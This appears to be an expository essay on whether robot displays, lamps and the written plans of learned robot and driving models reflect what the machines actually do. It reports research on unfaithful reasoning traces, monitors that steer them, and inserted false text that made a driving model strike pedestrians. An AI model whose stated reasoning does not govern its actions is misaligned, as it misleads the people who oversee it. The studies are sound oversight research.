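Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, took up the case in which a robot can't do what it is trying to do. If a robot closes its hand around a cup that is too heavy and then stops, a bystander can't tell whether it has failed, finished or paused. Kwon and colleagues wanted the movement to show both what the robot was attempting and why it couldn't succeed. Their software searches for a movement that resembles a successful attempt as closely as possible while respecting the robot's physical limits:

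minimise difference(attempt, successful movement), subject to what the robot can physically do

When a robot tries to lift a cup that is too heavy, its hand stays in place, but the rest of its arm can still rise as it would in a successful lift, so the robot looks like it is straining. In a user study, these movements helped people understand what the robot was trying to do and what was stopping it, and made them more willing to work with it again.

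The straining is a display that does nothing to raise the cup. The arm rises because a program is imitating a successful lift. The display can still be accurate, because it shows a failure the robot has already identified. But if the robot has misread its force sensor, it will strain in the same way at a light cup.

### Glances that give an answer away

People reveal things through movements they don't intend as signals, such as a glance at the card they hope to play. Mutlu, Yamaoka and colleagues (2009), in *Nonverbal Leakage in Robots*, tested whether a robot's glances would also reveal information. They used Robovie, a robot with simple, stylised features, and Geminoid, an android that closely resembles a person. The robot "chose" one of several objects on a table, and a participant tried to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. In one condition, the robot glanced at the chosen object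 before answering.

People who saw the glances needed fewer questions and less time to find the object. Most did not report noticing the cue when the experimenters asked later. Gaze is an unusual kind of display because people can't easily question a signal they don't know they are using. If they are unsure about a coloured light, they can ask what it means or ignore it.

A person's glance at a card is informative partly because glances are hard to suppress, whereas the robot's glance was deliberately programmed. The researchers directed it at the object the robot had selected, so it matched the robot's actual choice, but they could as easily have directed it at another object. Participants still seem to have used the glance much as they would a human one.

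When a robot has to turn its camera towards an object before picking it up, the camera's direction is better evidence of the robot's intent than decorative eyes are, since pointing the camera elsewhere would delay the robot or spoil its grip. Many robots have cameras that cover a wide area and decorative eyes that move independently, so the eyes may point at a person whom the software has not detected.

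### Kismet's face and the variables behind it

A robot's software can clearly represent goals and failures, but it is less clear what a smile could correspond to. The classic attempt to link facial expressions to internal states is Kismet, a robot head that Cynthia Breazeal built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1990s. In *Emotion and Sociable Humanoid Robots*, Breazeal (2003) describes how Kismet's expressions depend on several layers of internal variables.

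The most basic layer consists of three "drives", for social contact, stimulation and rest. Each has a level that changes over time, and the software tries to keep that level within a range. The stimulation drive leaves its range in one direction if nobody plays with the robot, and in the other if somebody constantly waves toys at it.

The software also evaluates what the cameras and microphones pick up. It converts these evaluations and the state of the drives into three quantities: arousal, valence (how positive or negative the situation is) and stance (how far the robot should approach or withdraw). These define a point in a three-dimensional space. Programs that Breazeal named after emotions, such as fear, joy and anger, compete to respond to the situation. The face blends stored expressions, giving more weight to those close to the current point, so it can change gradually as well as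 switch from one emotion to another.

When someone pushes a toy too close to Kismet's face, the robot's arousal rises, its valence falls and its stance shifts towards withdrawal. The fear program then outcompetes the others, the face looks frightened and the head pulls back. Because the expression and the retreat have the same cause, a person who sees the face and expects the robot to withdraw will usually be right.

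A scripted expression, by contrast, shows only that its trigger has occurred. For example, a receptionist robot might play a stored smile whenever its camera detects a visitor. The smile shows that the robot has detected a face, but not that it is ready to help, because it would smile the same way with a low battery, a full appointment book or a faulty arm.

Breazeal also designed Kismet's expressions for effect, so the contrast with the receptionist is not a clean one. She modelled Kismet's exchanges with people on those between infants and their caregivers. A frightened face was supposed to make people back off, and a bored or sad one to make them play. The drives exist partly so that the face will have this influence. Kismet differs from the receptionist because the variables behind its expressions also control other behaviour. If an engineer added a variable called "happiness" and connected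 it only to the corners of the mouth, the smile would track it perfectly, but people could not use the smile to predict what the robot would do.

Kismet's "fear" is real in the sense that it makes the robot withdraw, but the robot's architecture is no evidence that it feels afraid. Whether it is wrong for a machine to display an emotion it doesn't feel is a separate ethical question.

### A safety posture that looks like fear

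People also read emotions into postures that no emotion program produced. Agility Robotics, an American company, unveiled a two-legged warehouse robot called Digit 5 in September 2026. In its promotional video, the robot drops into a crouch when a person comes around a corner. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, wrote that it "cowers in apparent fear". The article is partly a joke, and one journalist's impression can't show how most warehouse workers will interpret the posture. But the robot does shrink down as a person approaches, much as a frightened animal might.

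The company explains the behaviour differently. The announcement Tangermann quotes says the robot monitors its surroundings for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) likewise reports that it stops or sits when necessary to avoid a collision. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, told another publication that these responses are "mitigations" that depend on the kind of human presence the robot detects.

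Agility Robotics presumably chose a sitting posture because a robot that is already close to the ground has less far to fall. A wheeled robot can cut its power and stay upright, but a standing biped may topple. Agility's *Built for the Real World*, written before the launch, explains that an earlier Digit could fall over if it lost contact with its external safety controller. The company later added a controlled stop that finishes before the power goes off. It also kept its robots behind physical barriers, which it wants Digit 5 to do without. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, an interview about the same plan, the robot is meant to recognise a person and then power off parts of itself so that it can't endanger them.

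According to Фокин (2026), in *Андроид Agility Robotics присел при опасном сближении с людьми*, a Russian report on the launch, Digit 5 weighs 129 kg and crouches to protect the person from the robot. A worker who sees the crouch as fear might think the robot is protecting itself, and walk closer to reassure it or make it duck for fun, when the sensible response is to keep away.

Unlike a scripted cower, though, the crouch follows from the detection of a person and changes what the robot can do next, if the system works as Agility describes. A worker who knew this could treat the crouch as an implicit cue that the robot had detected someone, but couldn't tell whom. If two people approached from opposite sides, the robot might be responding to only one of them.

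A robot that remains standing is harder to interpret. Digit 5 may be standing still because it has detected a person and judged that stopping is enough, or it may be standing still for another reason and not have detected anyone. It gives visual and audible alerts when it is about to move, but a worker who wants to walk past needs to know before then whether the robot has detected them.

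## Does the display measure the state it names?

A lamp labelled "holding still for you" might help a worker decide whether to walk past a standing robot, but its usefulness depends on what turns it on. The trigger might be the order to hold still, a reading from sensors in the robot's joints, or a message from a program that has since crashed. A worker on the warehouse floor couldn't tell which trigger the lamp used by looking at it, and on an ordinary day the lamp would be right in all three cases.

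### From sensor to lamp

A conventional indicator light is the last part of a short chain. A sensor produces a reading, or a program stores a value such as "holding". A controller, usually a small computer, applies a rule to the reading or value to select a colour, and a driver circuit supplies the current that lights the lamp. Each part uses only what it receives from the part before, so an error at the start reaches the lamp unless something in between detects it.

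| Kind of lamp | What turns it on | How it could be lit while the robot moves |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded | The order to stop | A motor fails to carry out the order |
| Measured | Joint sensors that read zero speed | A broken sensor reads zero |
| Set by an application | A message from a program | The program crashes, and nothing cancels its last message |

A commanded lamp is the cheapest to build because the order already exists as an electrical signal or a line of code. A measured lamp needs a sensor on the part that moves, and that sensor measures only some of what the label describes. Zero speed at the joints shows that the robot is still now, but not that it has detected the worker, which only its vision software can estimate, or that it will stay still for the next five seconds.

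A lamp set by an application can report states that no single sensor could measure, such as waiting for another robot to move. CoBot's lights worked this way. The weakness of these lamps is that they can go stale. Many LED strips hold the last colour they received until a new one arrives, so if the program crashes, the strip goes on showing the colour from the program's final moment. (A written plan from a learned model is also a display set by software, though no engineer wrote the rule that produces it.)

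A light that is off can be just as ambiguous. Garmin's *Status LED* (2026), a manual page for a car camera, gives two meanings for an unlit light: the device has no power, or somebody is viewing or exporting videos and the camera isn't recording. A broken light would look the same. On the same device, flashing green means either that the software is starting up or that a camera has come unplugged, so a driver who assumes the software is still starting may set off without a working camera.

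### The valve light at Three Mile Island

The best-known case of a commanded indicator misleading people is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March, the station's second reactor lost its normal supply of feedwater, which draws heat out of the reactor's cooling system. According to BTW Media, pressure in that system rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water kept escaping through it.

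The control room had an indicator light for this valve. The official inquiry, by the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), found that the light "showed only that the signal had been sent" to close the valve. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. The leak went on for about two hours and 22 minutes, according to BTW Media, until they shut a second valve further along the same pipe.

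Meanwhile, other instruments pointed to the leak. The drain pipe beyond the valve was hotter than normal, pressure in the cooling system was falling, radiation in the containment building was rising, and the building's sump was filling with water. But this evidence was much harder to use than a single light. According to the President's Commission, more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and several instruments went off their scales. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed.

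The operators also misunderstood the water level in the pressurizer, the tank that keeps the cooling system under pressure. The level was rising, and their training had taught them to hold it steady. They worried that the system was filling up completely, when it was losing water. An emergency system had started pumping in water automatically, and they cut its flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the reactor core was then out of the water for long periods. The metal casing failed on around 90% of the fuel rods, and temperatures in the upper part of the core may have passed 4,000°F (about 2,200°C). Almost all of the radioactive iodine released from the fuel stayed inside the plant. The commission put the cost of the accident at between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the plant could be repaired, and more if it couldn't.

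The light was one of several causes of the accident. It hid the fact that the valve was stuck open, which would have explained all the other readings. But the commission concluded that even with the valve stuck open, the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the emergency pumps alone. It also criticised their training, their written procedures, the manufacturer and the regulator. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, and operators there also interfered with the emergency pumps. The consequences were minor because that plant was running at only 9% power and the operators isolated the valve after about 20 minutes. Nobody passed the lesson on to other plants.

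Experience would not have warned the operators about the light. An indicator that shows the command is right whenever the equipment carries it out, so it can agree for years with one that measures the equipment's actual state. The two differ only when the equipment fails, which is when people most need the indicator. Similarly, if a robot's "gripper closed" lamp lit whenever the gripper was commanded to close, it would be right for thousands of successful grips but would still light the first time the fingers jammed open.

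### Camera lights

The light beside a laptop's camera is a familiar status display, and manufacturers build it in two ways. Some wire the light to the camera sensor's power supply, so software can't turn off one without the other. In other designs, a program controls the light separately from the camera, so the light is only as reliable as that program. Security researchers have bypassed software-controlled lights, allowing a camera to record while its light stayed off.

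Many software-controlled lights have a settings menu, so they can be made uninformative without an attack. *Changing the Indicator Display*, a page from a camera's operating manual, describes settings that turn the light on only when someone accesses the camera, only when a built-in sensor triggers, or never during normal operation. A visitor who sees that the light is off can't know which setting the owner chose.

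According to Fieldy's *LED System Manual*, the light on this wearable recorder is solid white during recording, unless the owner has disabled it. A blinking white light, meaning "muted or out of storage", appears whatever the settings. With the recording light disabled, the device is therefore dark while it records and blinks when it is muted or full. The owner can interpret this correctly, but most other people present would presumably assume that the device is recording when it blinks and off when it is dark.

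A light on the sensor's power line is the better design for a laptop, whose camera is off most of the time. It would be much less useful on a robot that steers by its cameras, because the light would be on all day. People around the robot already know it can see. They want to know whether a person is watching through it, and the light can't show that, because the sensor draws the same power whether its images go to the robot's navigation software or to a stranger's headset.

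### Who is operating the home robot?

1X opened orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home, in October 2025. In the launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) say owners can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide the robot through chores it doesn't know. During a session, an employee at the company's California headquarters sees and hears through the robot's cameras and microphones, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*.

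This help may account for much of what NEO does. Fortune (2025) reported that the robot performed none of its tasks autonomously in a test with a Wall Street Journal reporter. 1X advertises NEO as autonomous by default, but a year after the launch, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) still described the robot as controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

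NEO has a ring of light on each side of its head. 1X's product page, *NEO*, says these "Emotive Ear Rings" communicate the robot's "state and status (battery, attention, etc.)", and 1X used the same words on its order page at the launch. That description doesn't mention a remote operator, except perhaps under "etc.", and the launch announcement doesn't mention an operator light. Press reports are more specific but differ slightly. BGR reports that the ears turn blue when an operator has permission to take over. Gadget Review's *This $20,000 Robot Lets Remote Operators Watch You Through Its Eyes* says that, according to 1X, the rings light up when remote control is active.

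Permission to connect and an actual connection are different states. Suppose an owner books a session from 2:00 to 3:00, and the operator connects at 2:10 and leaves at 2:40. A light that follows permission would be blue for the full hour, including thirty minutes when nobody was connected. That error is on the safe side, but the same light would stay dark if someone connected at midnight without a booking. A light that follows the connection would turn blue at midnight, provided the intruder used a route that the light's software monitors.

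The published safeguards usefully restrict remote operation, but they don't make the light accurate. 1X says that nobody operates NEO remotely without the owner's approval, Jewiss reports in *If You're Looking to Buy a $20K Home Robot*. The owner's app can restrict operators to certain hours, keep the robot out of chosen areas and blur people's faces, according to Ynetnews' *NEO*, and BGR adds that owners can end a session at any time. But if one program both admits the operator and sets the light's colour, a single fault or break-in could make the permissions and the light fail together.

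A lamp is also harder to wire to an operator's presence than to a camera's power. The cameras, microphones and radio may be running whether or not anyone is connected, so there may be no wire that carries current only when a person is watching. A program then has to detect the connection and report it.

The rings also signal other things. Dezeen's *Scandi robot servant Neo Gamma is dressed head-to-toe in beige knitwear* reports that on an earlier model they lit up to show that the robot was talking or listening. If the battery runs low during an operator's session, the robot needs a rule for which message the rings show, as on CoBot, where an obstacle removed the progress bar. The operator signal should take priority over any other message.

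It is also unclear who counts as an operator. 1X advertises that owners can pilot NEO "from anywhere in the world" with the app and a headset. A guest or childminder has as much reason to know that an owner is piloting the robot as that an employee in California is, and never gave permission for either. A dark ring also doesn't mean that footage stays private. 1X uses data from real tasks to improve NEO, although its FAQ, quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025), says owners can opt out.

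Promotional videos can also leave unclear who is controlling the robot. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) examined ten videos from six robot makers and found that three, all from Figure, were labelled as autonomous. One had partial labels, five had none, and the site could not check the last. None indicated when a person was steering. 1X's chief executive says text overlays mark the autonomous actions in its launch video, so viewers have to infer from a missing label that a person is in control. The robot itself shows a blue light when an operator is in control, and people have to infer autonomy when that light is absent.

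Other machines can show clearly who is in control, such as the Engineered Arts robot whose head turns cyan for a remote operator. LSST's *Change of Operating Mode*, a manual page for a telescope's control system, describes a screen with a green frame on the device in command and a red frame on all the others. Once the handheld controller has command, no other device can request it until the controller disconnects or hands it over. Because exactly one device is in charge at a time, the frames can show definitively which one it is. Control isn't divided as clearly in a robot that blends its own balance control with a person's hand movements. The telescope's frames are also visible only to people looking at a control screen, whereas a home robot has to inform whoever is in the room.

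### The reports a G1 sends elsewhere

A robot's lights can all be accurate and still leave out something people nearby would want to know. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) found that the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, sent data to remote servers every 300 seconds without notifying the user or asking for explicit consent. The connections opened within five seconds of start-up. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), the full report behind the paper, says they continue for as long as the robot runs.

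Each message was about 4.5 kilobytes and contained the battery's voltages and temperatures, the robot's tilt, the torque and temperature of every joint, the load on its processors, and a list of which services were switched on, including voice and perception. This is a detailed status display, but the robot sends it to a distant server. A person standing beside the robot gets far less information about its condition and no sign that the report was sent.

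The evidence for eavesdropping is weaker. The paper's abstract calls the G1 a "covert surveillance node", and the researchers found that the robot's microphones continuously streamed audio to its internal network without any indicator for the user. They also found software for sending video to the cloud, but they write that their limited inspection could not confirm that these channels were used for surveillance. The messages they decoded average about 15 bytes a second, far too little for sound or pictures. They also report a rate of about one megabit a second for the main connection, thousands of times more than those messages need, and don't explain the difference.

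The captured session lasted only ten minutes, long enough for two or three messages. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, a security company that develops the kind of defences the paper argues for. Neither fact undermines the central finding about undisclosed status reports, which is based on messages the researchers captured and read.

Later accounts can make the finding sound stronger than it was. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, lists "recurrent audio capture" among the data the G1 reportedly sent to distant servers. It also argues that the G1's weaknesses are relevant to Unitree's four-legged robots, which share its software architecture and cloud service. That inference is reasonable, but it isn't based on measurements of what those robots transmit.

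The designer of a data transmission light would need to define carefully what counts as transmission. If the light followed the network connection, it would be on almost constantly, like a camera light on a robot that navigates by sight. It would be more informative if it came on only when sound or pictures left the robot, but it would then depend on software to sort the traffic, and on the manufacturer to write that software honestly.

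### When the experimenter works the lamp

Laboratory studies provide little evidence of how often robot displays are wrong, because the experimenter often controls both the display and the behaviour. Wizard of Oz studies, which use hidden operators, are common in research on human-robot interaction. *Wizard of Oz studies in HRI* (Riek, 2012) reviews them systematically and proposes guidelines for reporting them. Researchers still use the method, as in the museum trial published in June 2026.

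On a working robot, the lamp can indicate a jammed wheel only if a sensor detects the jam and a program changes the lamp in response. In a Wizard of Oz study, an operator follows a script for stopping the robot and turning the lamp red. The lamp matches the behaviour because the script determines both, but the robot people eventually buy has no such script. Participants may learn to rely on the lamp, and this may be sensible in the laboratory, but the lamp's accuracy there depends on the operator's competence.

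Studies without a hidden operator often have the same limitation, because the researchers choose which signal goes with which action. To learn how often a red light correctly indicates a fault, researchers would have to run a robot on its own software for weeks, record its light and its faults separately, and count how often they disagree. None of the experiments on lights, gestures and gaze in the preceding sections did this.

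Researchers have long relied on the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person operates the robot. This is indirect evidence that people can't easily tell from a robot's behaviour that someone is operating it. People at home with a remotely operated humanoid are probably no better at telling, so they depend on the operator light.

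## Do a learned robot's stated plans govern what it does?

A robot that displays a written plan may not follow it. In tests on robot arms and driving models, stated plans influenced some actions, such as which object an arm reached for or whether a car braked, but had little connection with other actions.

A status lamp is set by the robot's state, but a reasoning trace is written before the robot moves, so in some models rewriting the trace may change what the robot does. DeepThinkVLA, a model for robot arms, turns camera images, an instruction and its own trace into ten short movements. It doesn't have to use all three, so the trace may have little influence if the images and instruction already settle what to do. In OmniDrive, a driving model, the component that plans the path doesn't receive the text at all, according to *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action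 Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026). A passenger reading the text on a screen couldn't tell whether the component that plans the path receives it.

### Overwriting the plan

Foutter and colleagues define faithfulness by what happens when someone changes the text. In their driving model, a trace has three steps: a description of the scene, a justification for the next manoeuvre, and a decision such as "lane keeping" or "turn right". Call the steps z₁ to z_K (here K = 3), the camera view and other observations o, and the action a. Someone overwrites step k with different text, z′, and the model writes any steps that remain. The trace is faithful if

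P(a | do(zₖ = z′), o, earlier steps) = the average of P(a | z_K) over the later steps that follow from z′

The "do" marks text that someone has set from outside, rather than text the model wrote. The observations appear on the left of the equation but not on the right, so the camera view can affect the action only through the text. If someone changes "lane keeping" to "turn right", the car has to turn right, even if everything in view favours staying in lane.

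A stated plan can't fully determine what a robot does. The words "turn right" don't give the position of the kerb, so a car also needs its cameras to make the turn. Experimenters therefore usually apply a looser test, in which they change the meaning of the plan, keep everything else the same, and check whether the action changes to match. A change in the action isn't enough unless it fits the new plan, because any unfamiliar text might disturb a neural network's output.

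### Agreement without influence

Checking whether a trace agrees with the action is much easier. Foutter and colleagues compare five pairs: the camera view and the description, the description and the justification, the justification and the decision, the path and the decision, and the path and the justification. A trace is consistent only if all five pairs agree. They show that, given a perfect judge, a faithful trace would always pass, but an unfaithful one can pass too. A model may work out its path directly from the camera images and write a matching plan from the same images, without the plan influencing the path.

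*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested ORION, a driving model that writes a description of the scene, a list of important objects and a driving instruction before it plans a path. In a simulator, ORION's stated intention to speed up, slow down or hold its speed matched its behaviour 74–100% of the time, depending on the situation and the distance to the hazard. This was the best overall result among the three models tested.

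The researchers then took a trace that had accompanied braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road. ORION's planned path became shorter at 81.9% of steps, and was 44 cm shorter on average over three seconds. Shuffling the words into nonsense gave almost the same result (81.4% and 43 cm). A trace that only repeated the word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect. Of the traces the researchers wrote by hand, only an order to accelerate made the car brake more than usual.

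ORION's text therefore affects its driving, but not through what the text means. The text agrees well with the car's behaviour, so someone could discover this only by editing the text. In scenes with a pedestrian, the text also described things that weren't there 60–72% of the time.

### Training for consistency

A driving model's planned paths can improve without its traces improving. Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of Alpamayo, a family of driving models from Nvidia, before and after reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results). For 200 scenes, an annotator judged whether the two versions' traces differed in substance and whether each trace fitted the scene. The researchers also recorded which version planned a path closer to an expert driver's. The retrained version's sideways accuracy improved most reliably where its trace was also better, but its paths often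 improved where the trace was no better, and sometimes where it was worse.

This is only weak evidence that the model acts without relying on its stated plan, because a model can get better at carrying out the same plan. A learner driver's parking, for example, improves without any change in the intention to park.

Foutter and colleagues then tried rewarding consistency directly. They built Pinocchio, a critic model that estimates the probability, c(u, v), that two parts of a trace agree, or that the text agrees with the camera view or the path. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the labels for training it, after a trial in which Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87–95% of examples, depending on the pair. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the driving model's reward was

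reward = −(path error) + Σ log c(u, v)

with the sum running over the five pairs. A pair that is certain to agree costs nothing, since log 1 = 0, and a doubtful pair lowers the reward.

On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, 61.4% of the resulting traces passed all five checks, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths and 57.5% for one rewarded for reasoning like an expert. The first model's path error was about 4% larger than that of the model rewarded only for accuracy. Gemini also judged these results, so the score partly measures how well the model learned Gemini's standards.

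The gain was less impressive in emergencies. Foutter and colleagues edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes and counted the scenes in which both the text and the path were appropriate to the hazard. Their model succeeded in five scenes (7.6%) and Alpamayo 1.5 in three (4.6%). They describe this difference of two scenes as a 1.6-fold improvement.

Consistency training also can't rule out that camera input affects the robot's actions without passing through the stated plan, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge. Training that rewards or penalizes a model's written reasoning can change what it writes without changing how it acts.

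### Stated grasps and moving fingers

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, asked whether a monitor could correct a faulty trace while a model was still writing it, and whether the robot would then act on the correction. Their monitor, TRUST, is a separate model that receives the robot's camera images and the text so far. It estimates the probability that the finished trace will be correct, without access to the robot model's internal activations. If the estimate falls below a threshold, TRUST takes the ten most likely next words (or fragments of words) and reweights them:

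new weight of w ∝ P(w) · exp(β · (score(w) − average score))

P(w) is the robot model's own probability for the word w. The score is the log-odds that the trace will end up correct if w comes next, and β sets how strongly TRUST steers.

TRUST corrected much of what DeepThinkVLA wrote during simulated tabletop tasks. As judged by another AI model, the share of correct claims about whether the robot was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, and the share about what to do next rose from 68.8% to 85.9%. But the robot's success rate did not improve, going from 78.9% to 78.3% over 1,509 episodes. Steering the text turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

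The researchers then compared the text with how the robot's fingers moved. About 81% of DeepThinkVLA's traces contained an intention to grasp or release something. In the ten movements after such a trace, the fingers moved as stated in 9.0% of cases and the opposite way in 14.9%. In the remaining 76.1%, they moved by no more than 2 mm.

The 76.1% is less damning than it looks. An arm on its way to a cup should often keep its fingers still for the next ten movements, even if the plan is to grasp the cup. The opposite movements are harder to excuse. After a stated intention to release, the fingers closed in 23.7% of cases and opened in only 8.7%. (A few of these may be false alarms, if the keyword search counted "open the drawer" as opening the gripper. A robot has to close its fingers on the handle to do that.)

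In a further test, Karnik and colleagues replaced the trace and ran the same 100 episodes each time:

| Trace given to DeepThinkVLA | Task success |
|---|---|
| Its own | 86% |
| Corrected | 89% |
| False about what the robot is holding | 87% |
| False about which object is which | 87% |
| False about where things are | 88% |
| Reversed action, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
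| None | 91% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, though a test of this size could miss a change of up to about 10 percentage points. New text still changed the gripper's commands in 19–27% of the edited steps, but gibberish changed them about as often as false claims did. Reversing "grasp" and "release" barely changed how closely the hand approached the object.

### A correct trace and a wrong instruction

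In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) found a much stronger effect in the same model. They tested it on ten simulated tasks, such as turning on a stove or putting a bowl on a plate. They created wrong instructions by swapping object names, so "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". In the most important condition, the robot received a wrong instruction with the trace that DeepThinkVLA generates from the right one. Each row of the table covers 600 episodes.

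| Instruction | Trace | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The model's own, with objects renamed | 76.5% |
| Wrong | The model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong | Correct | 59.3% |

Supplying the correct trace restored 47.8 percentage points of success, and performance improved on all ten tasks. The robot had the same wrong instruction and the same starting scenes in both conditions, and only the inserted text named the right goal. The text must therefore have influenced the action through its meaning. (The inserted text had slightly different formatting from the model's own, which may have affected the size of the gain but couldn't have pointed the robot to the right object.)

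The trace didn't carry the whole goal, however. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that success with a correct trace would come within 5–15 percentage points of the normal rate, but it was 38 points lower. They also didn't test the wrong instruction with no trace, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of adding a correct trace from the benefit of removing a wrong one.

Both studies can be right, because they differ in how much the robot needed its trace. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction intact, so DeepThinkVLA could learn its goal from the instruction and do well even when the trace was gibberish. Trinh and colleagues took that source away, which made a correct trace valuable.

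The tasks also differed. Trinh and colleagues' ten tasks all take place in one scene, so the camera images can't show which task the robot should do. In three other sets of tasks, the images or the fixed type of job reveals more of the goal. Renaming objects in the trace lowered success on those sets by only 3–6 points, compared with 19 in the original run of the ten tasks.

The type of claim matters too. Trinh and colleagues compared six ways of corrupting the trace, and swapping object names did the most damage. An object's name identifies which of several things the robot should go for. A claim that the robot is holding a cup adds little, because its wrist camera can show whether the cup is there.

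These differences don't quite explain the gap between the two studies' results. Averaged over all four sets of tasks, renaming objects lowered performance by about 8 points in Trinh and colleagues' tests, while Karnik and colleagues' results make a drop of more than 5 unlikely. Their choice of episodes may explain the rest of the gap.

Such a robot's trace is better evidence of which object the arm is reaching for than of what its fingers are about to do, so a person with a hand near the gripper can't rely on the word "release".

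### Braking and steering

Correcting the text helped more in driving. Alpamayo 1.5 writes a single sentence, such as one about slowing for a stop sign, and a second network then produces a path from the model's internal representation of the images and the text. In one of Karnik and colleagues' examples, the car was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow, but the model's sentence mentioned only the green light for traffic going straight on. When the researchers replaced it with a sentence about stopping for the arrow, the new path had the car slowing towards a stop.

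TRUST raised the share of correct traces on Alpamayo 1.5 from 75.9% to 90.0%. The researchers then ran 888 simulated drives and examined 300 hard ones, in which the uncorrected car had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded human path. On these, TRUST increased the number of statements about braking from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total loss of speed after such statements nearly tripled. Collisions fell from 46 drives (15.33%) to 32 (10.67%).

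The hard drives were chosen because they went badly the first time, so some improvement was likely on any second attempt. But Karnik and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which generates four traces and keeps the one that TRUST scores highest. Collisions on the hard drives stayed at 15.33% with that method, so luck probably doesn't explain the fall in collisions with the other one. The simpler method did raise the share of correct traces to 85.9%, which suggests that more accurate text doesn't always make driving safer.

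Across all 888 drives, the collision rate fell from 16.22% to 15.32%, a difference small enough to be chance. The published percentages imply that collisions on the 588 easier drives rose slightly, from 98 to 104. TRUST also made the model take about 81% longer to produce each action, which is a serious drawback in a moving car.

Nguyen and colleagues confirmed that the meaning of Alpamayo 1.5's text affects its speed. On an empty simulated street, false text about a car ahead left it 20 metres behind where it would normally be after 5.9 seconds. Text about accelerating lengthened its planned path. The effects were three to five times weaker in an earlier version, Alpamayo R1, which lacked the later training to align text with action. Developers can apparently strengthen the link, though the newer version also had more training data and a stronger underlying model. Nguyen and colleagues treat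 these effect sizes as upper limits, because Alpamayo learned from real roads and probably relied more on its text when it saw a simulator's graphics.

A stronger link also makes false text more dangerous. When the researchers kept inserting text that the road was clear, Alpamayo 1.5 hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. Without the inserted text, it stopped every time. It also stopped for a car that filled the lane, regardless of the text, presumably because the visual evidence was strong. Passengers can use the text to understand what the car is doing only if the text governs the car, but then mistakes in the text can cause crashes.

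Alpamayo's text is a poor guide to steering. Manalu and colleagues collected scenes in which a model's own, unedited trace called for a move to the left or right, then checked on which side the planned path ended:

| Model | Scenes with a stated direction | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, first set of scenes | 202 | 187 (93%) |
| AutoVLA, second set of scenes | 74 | 66 (89%) |
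| Alpamayo R1, second set of scenes | 121 | 59 (49%) |
| Alpamayo 1.5, second set of scenes | 155 | 71 (46%) |

Alpamayo 1.5's text predicted its direction about as well as a coin toss would have. The measure may misjudge small manoeuvres, since a car that nudges left around a parked van on a right-hand bend can still end up to the right of where it started. Even so, the typical end points of Alpamayo 1.5's "left" and "right" paths differed by only 1 cm, compared with about 7 metres for AutoVLA on the first set.

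AutoVLA's text may be unfaithful despite its good score. Deleting its trace or replacing it with filler changed its path more than altering the stated decision did, so it may resemble ORION in this respect. Alpamayo 1.5 responded more to changes in meaning, but the largest effect was only about 19% as large as that of blanking its cameras. That is a demanding comparison, because a car needs to see the road whatever its plan.

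Manalu and colleagues also took objects that were given in the traces as reasons for acting, erased them from the camera images, and ran the model again. The new traces no longer included the objects, which is encouraging. But the paths didn't always follow the new plans. In one case Alpamayo 1.5's text changed from nudging right to nudging left, while the path stayed almost the same.

### Choosing a movement that fits the plan

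A robot can also check its movements against its plan before making them. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do What You Say* with a model that controls a robot arm. The model's plans were usually right, but its movements often failed to carry them out. For example, the plan might be to pick up the soup, but the arm would reach for the cream cheese.

The model first writes a step of the plan and generates ten candidate movement sequences. A simulator predicts the outcome of each, and a vision-language model, GPT-4o, compares the predicted final image with the plan. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes this check. The method had success rates of 94–97% on familiar tasks and beat other methods by up to 15% on new combinations of familiar skills.

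The check gives the plan an influence it may have lacked before. The network that generates movements may still make little use of the plan's text, but GPT-4o uses the text to choose among ten candidate movements. If someone rewrites the plan, the robot will choose a different movement, provided one of the candidates fits the new plan. The robot as a whole can then pass the looser overwriting test even if its movement network alone would fail.

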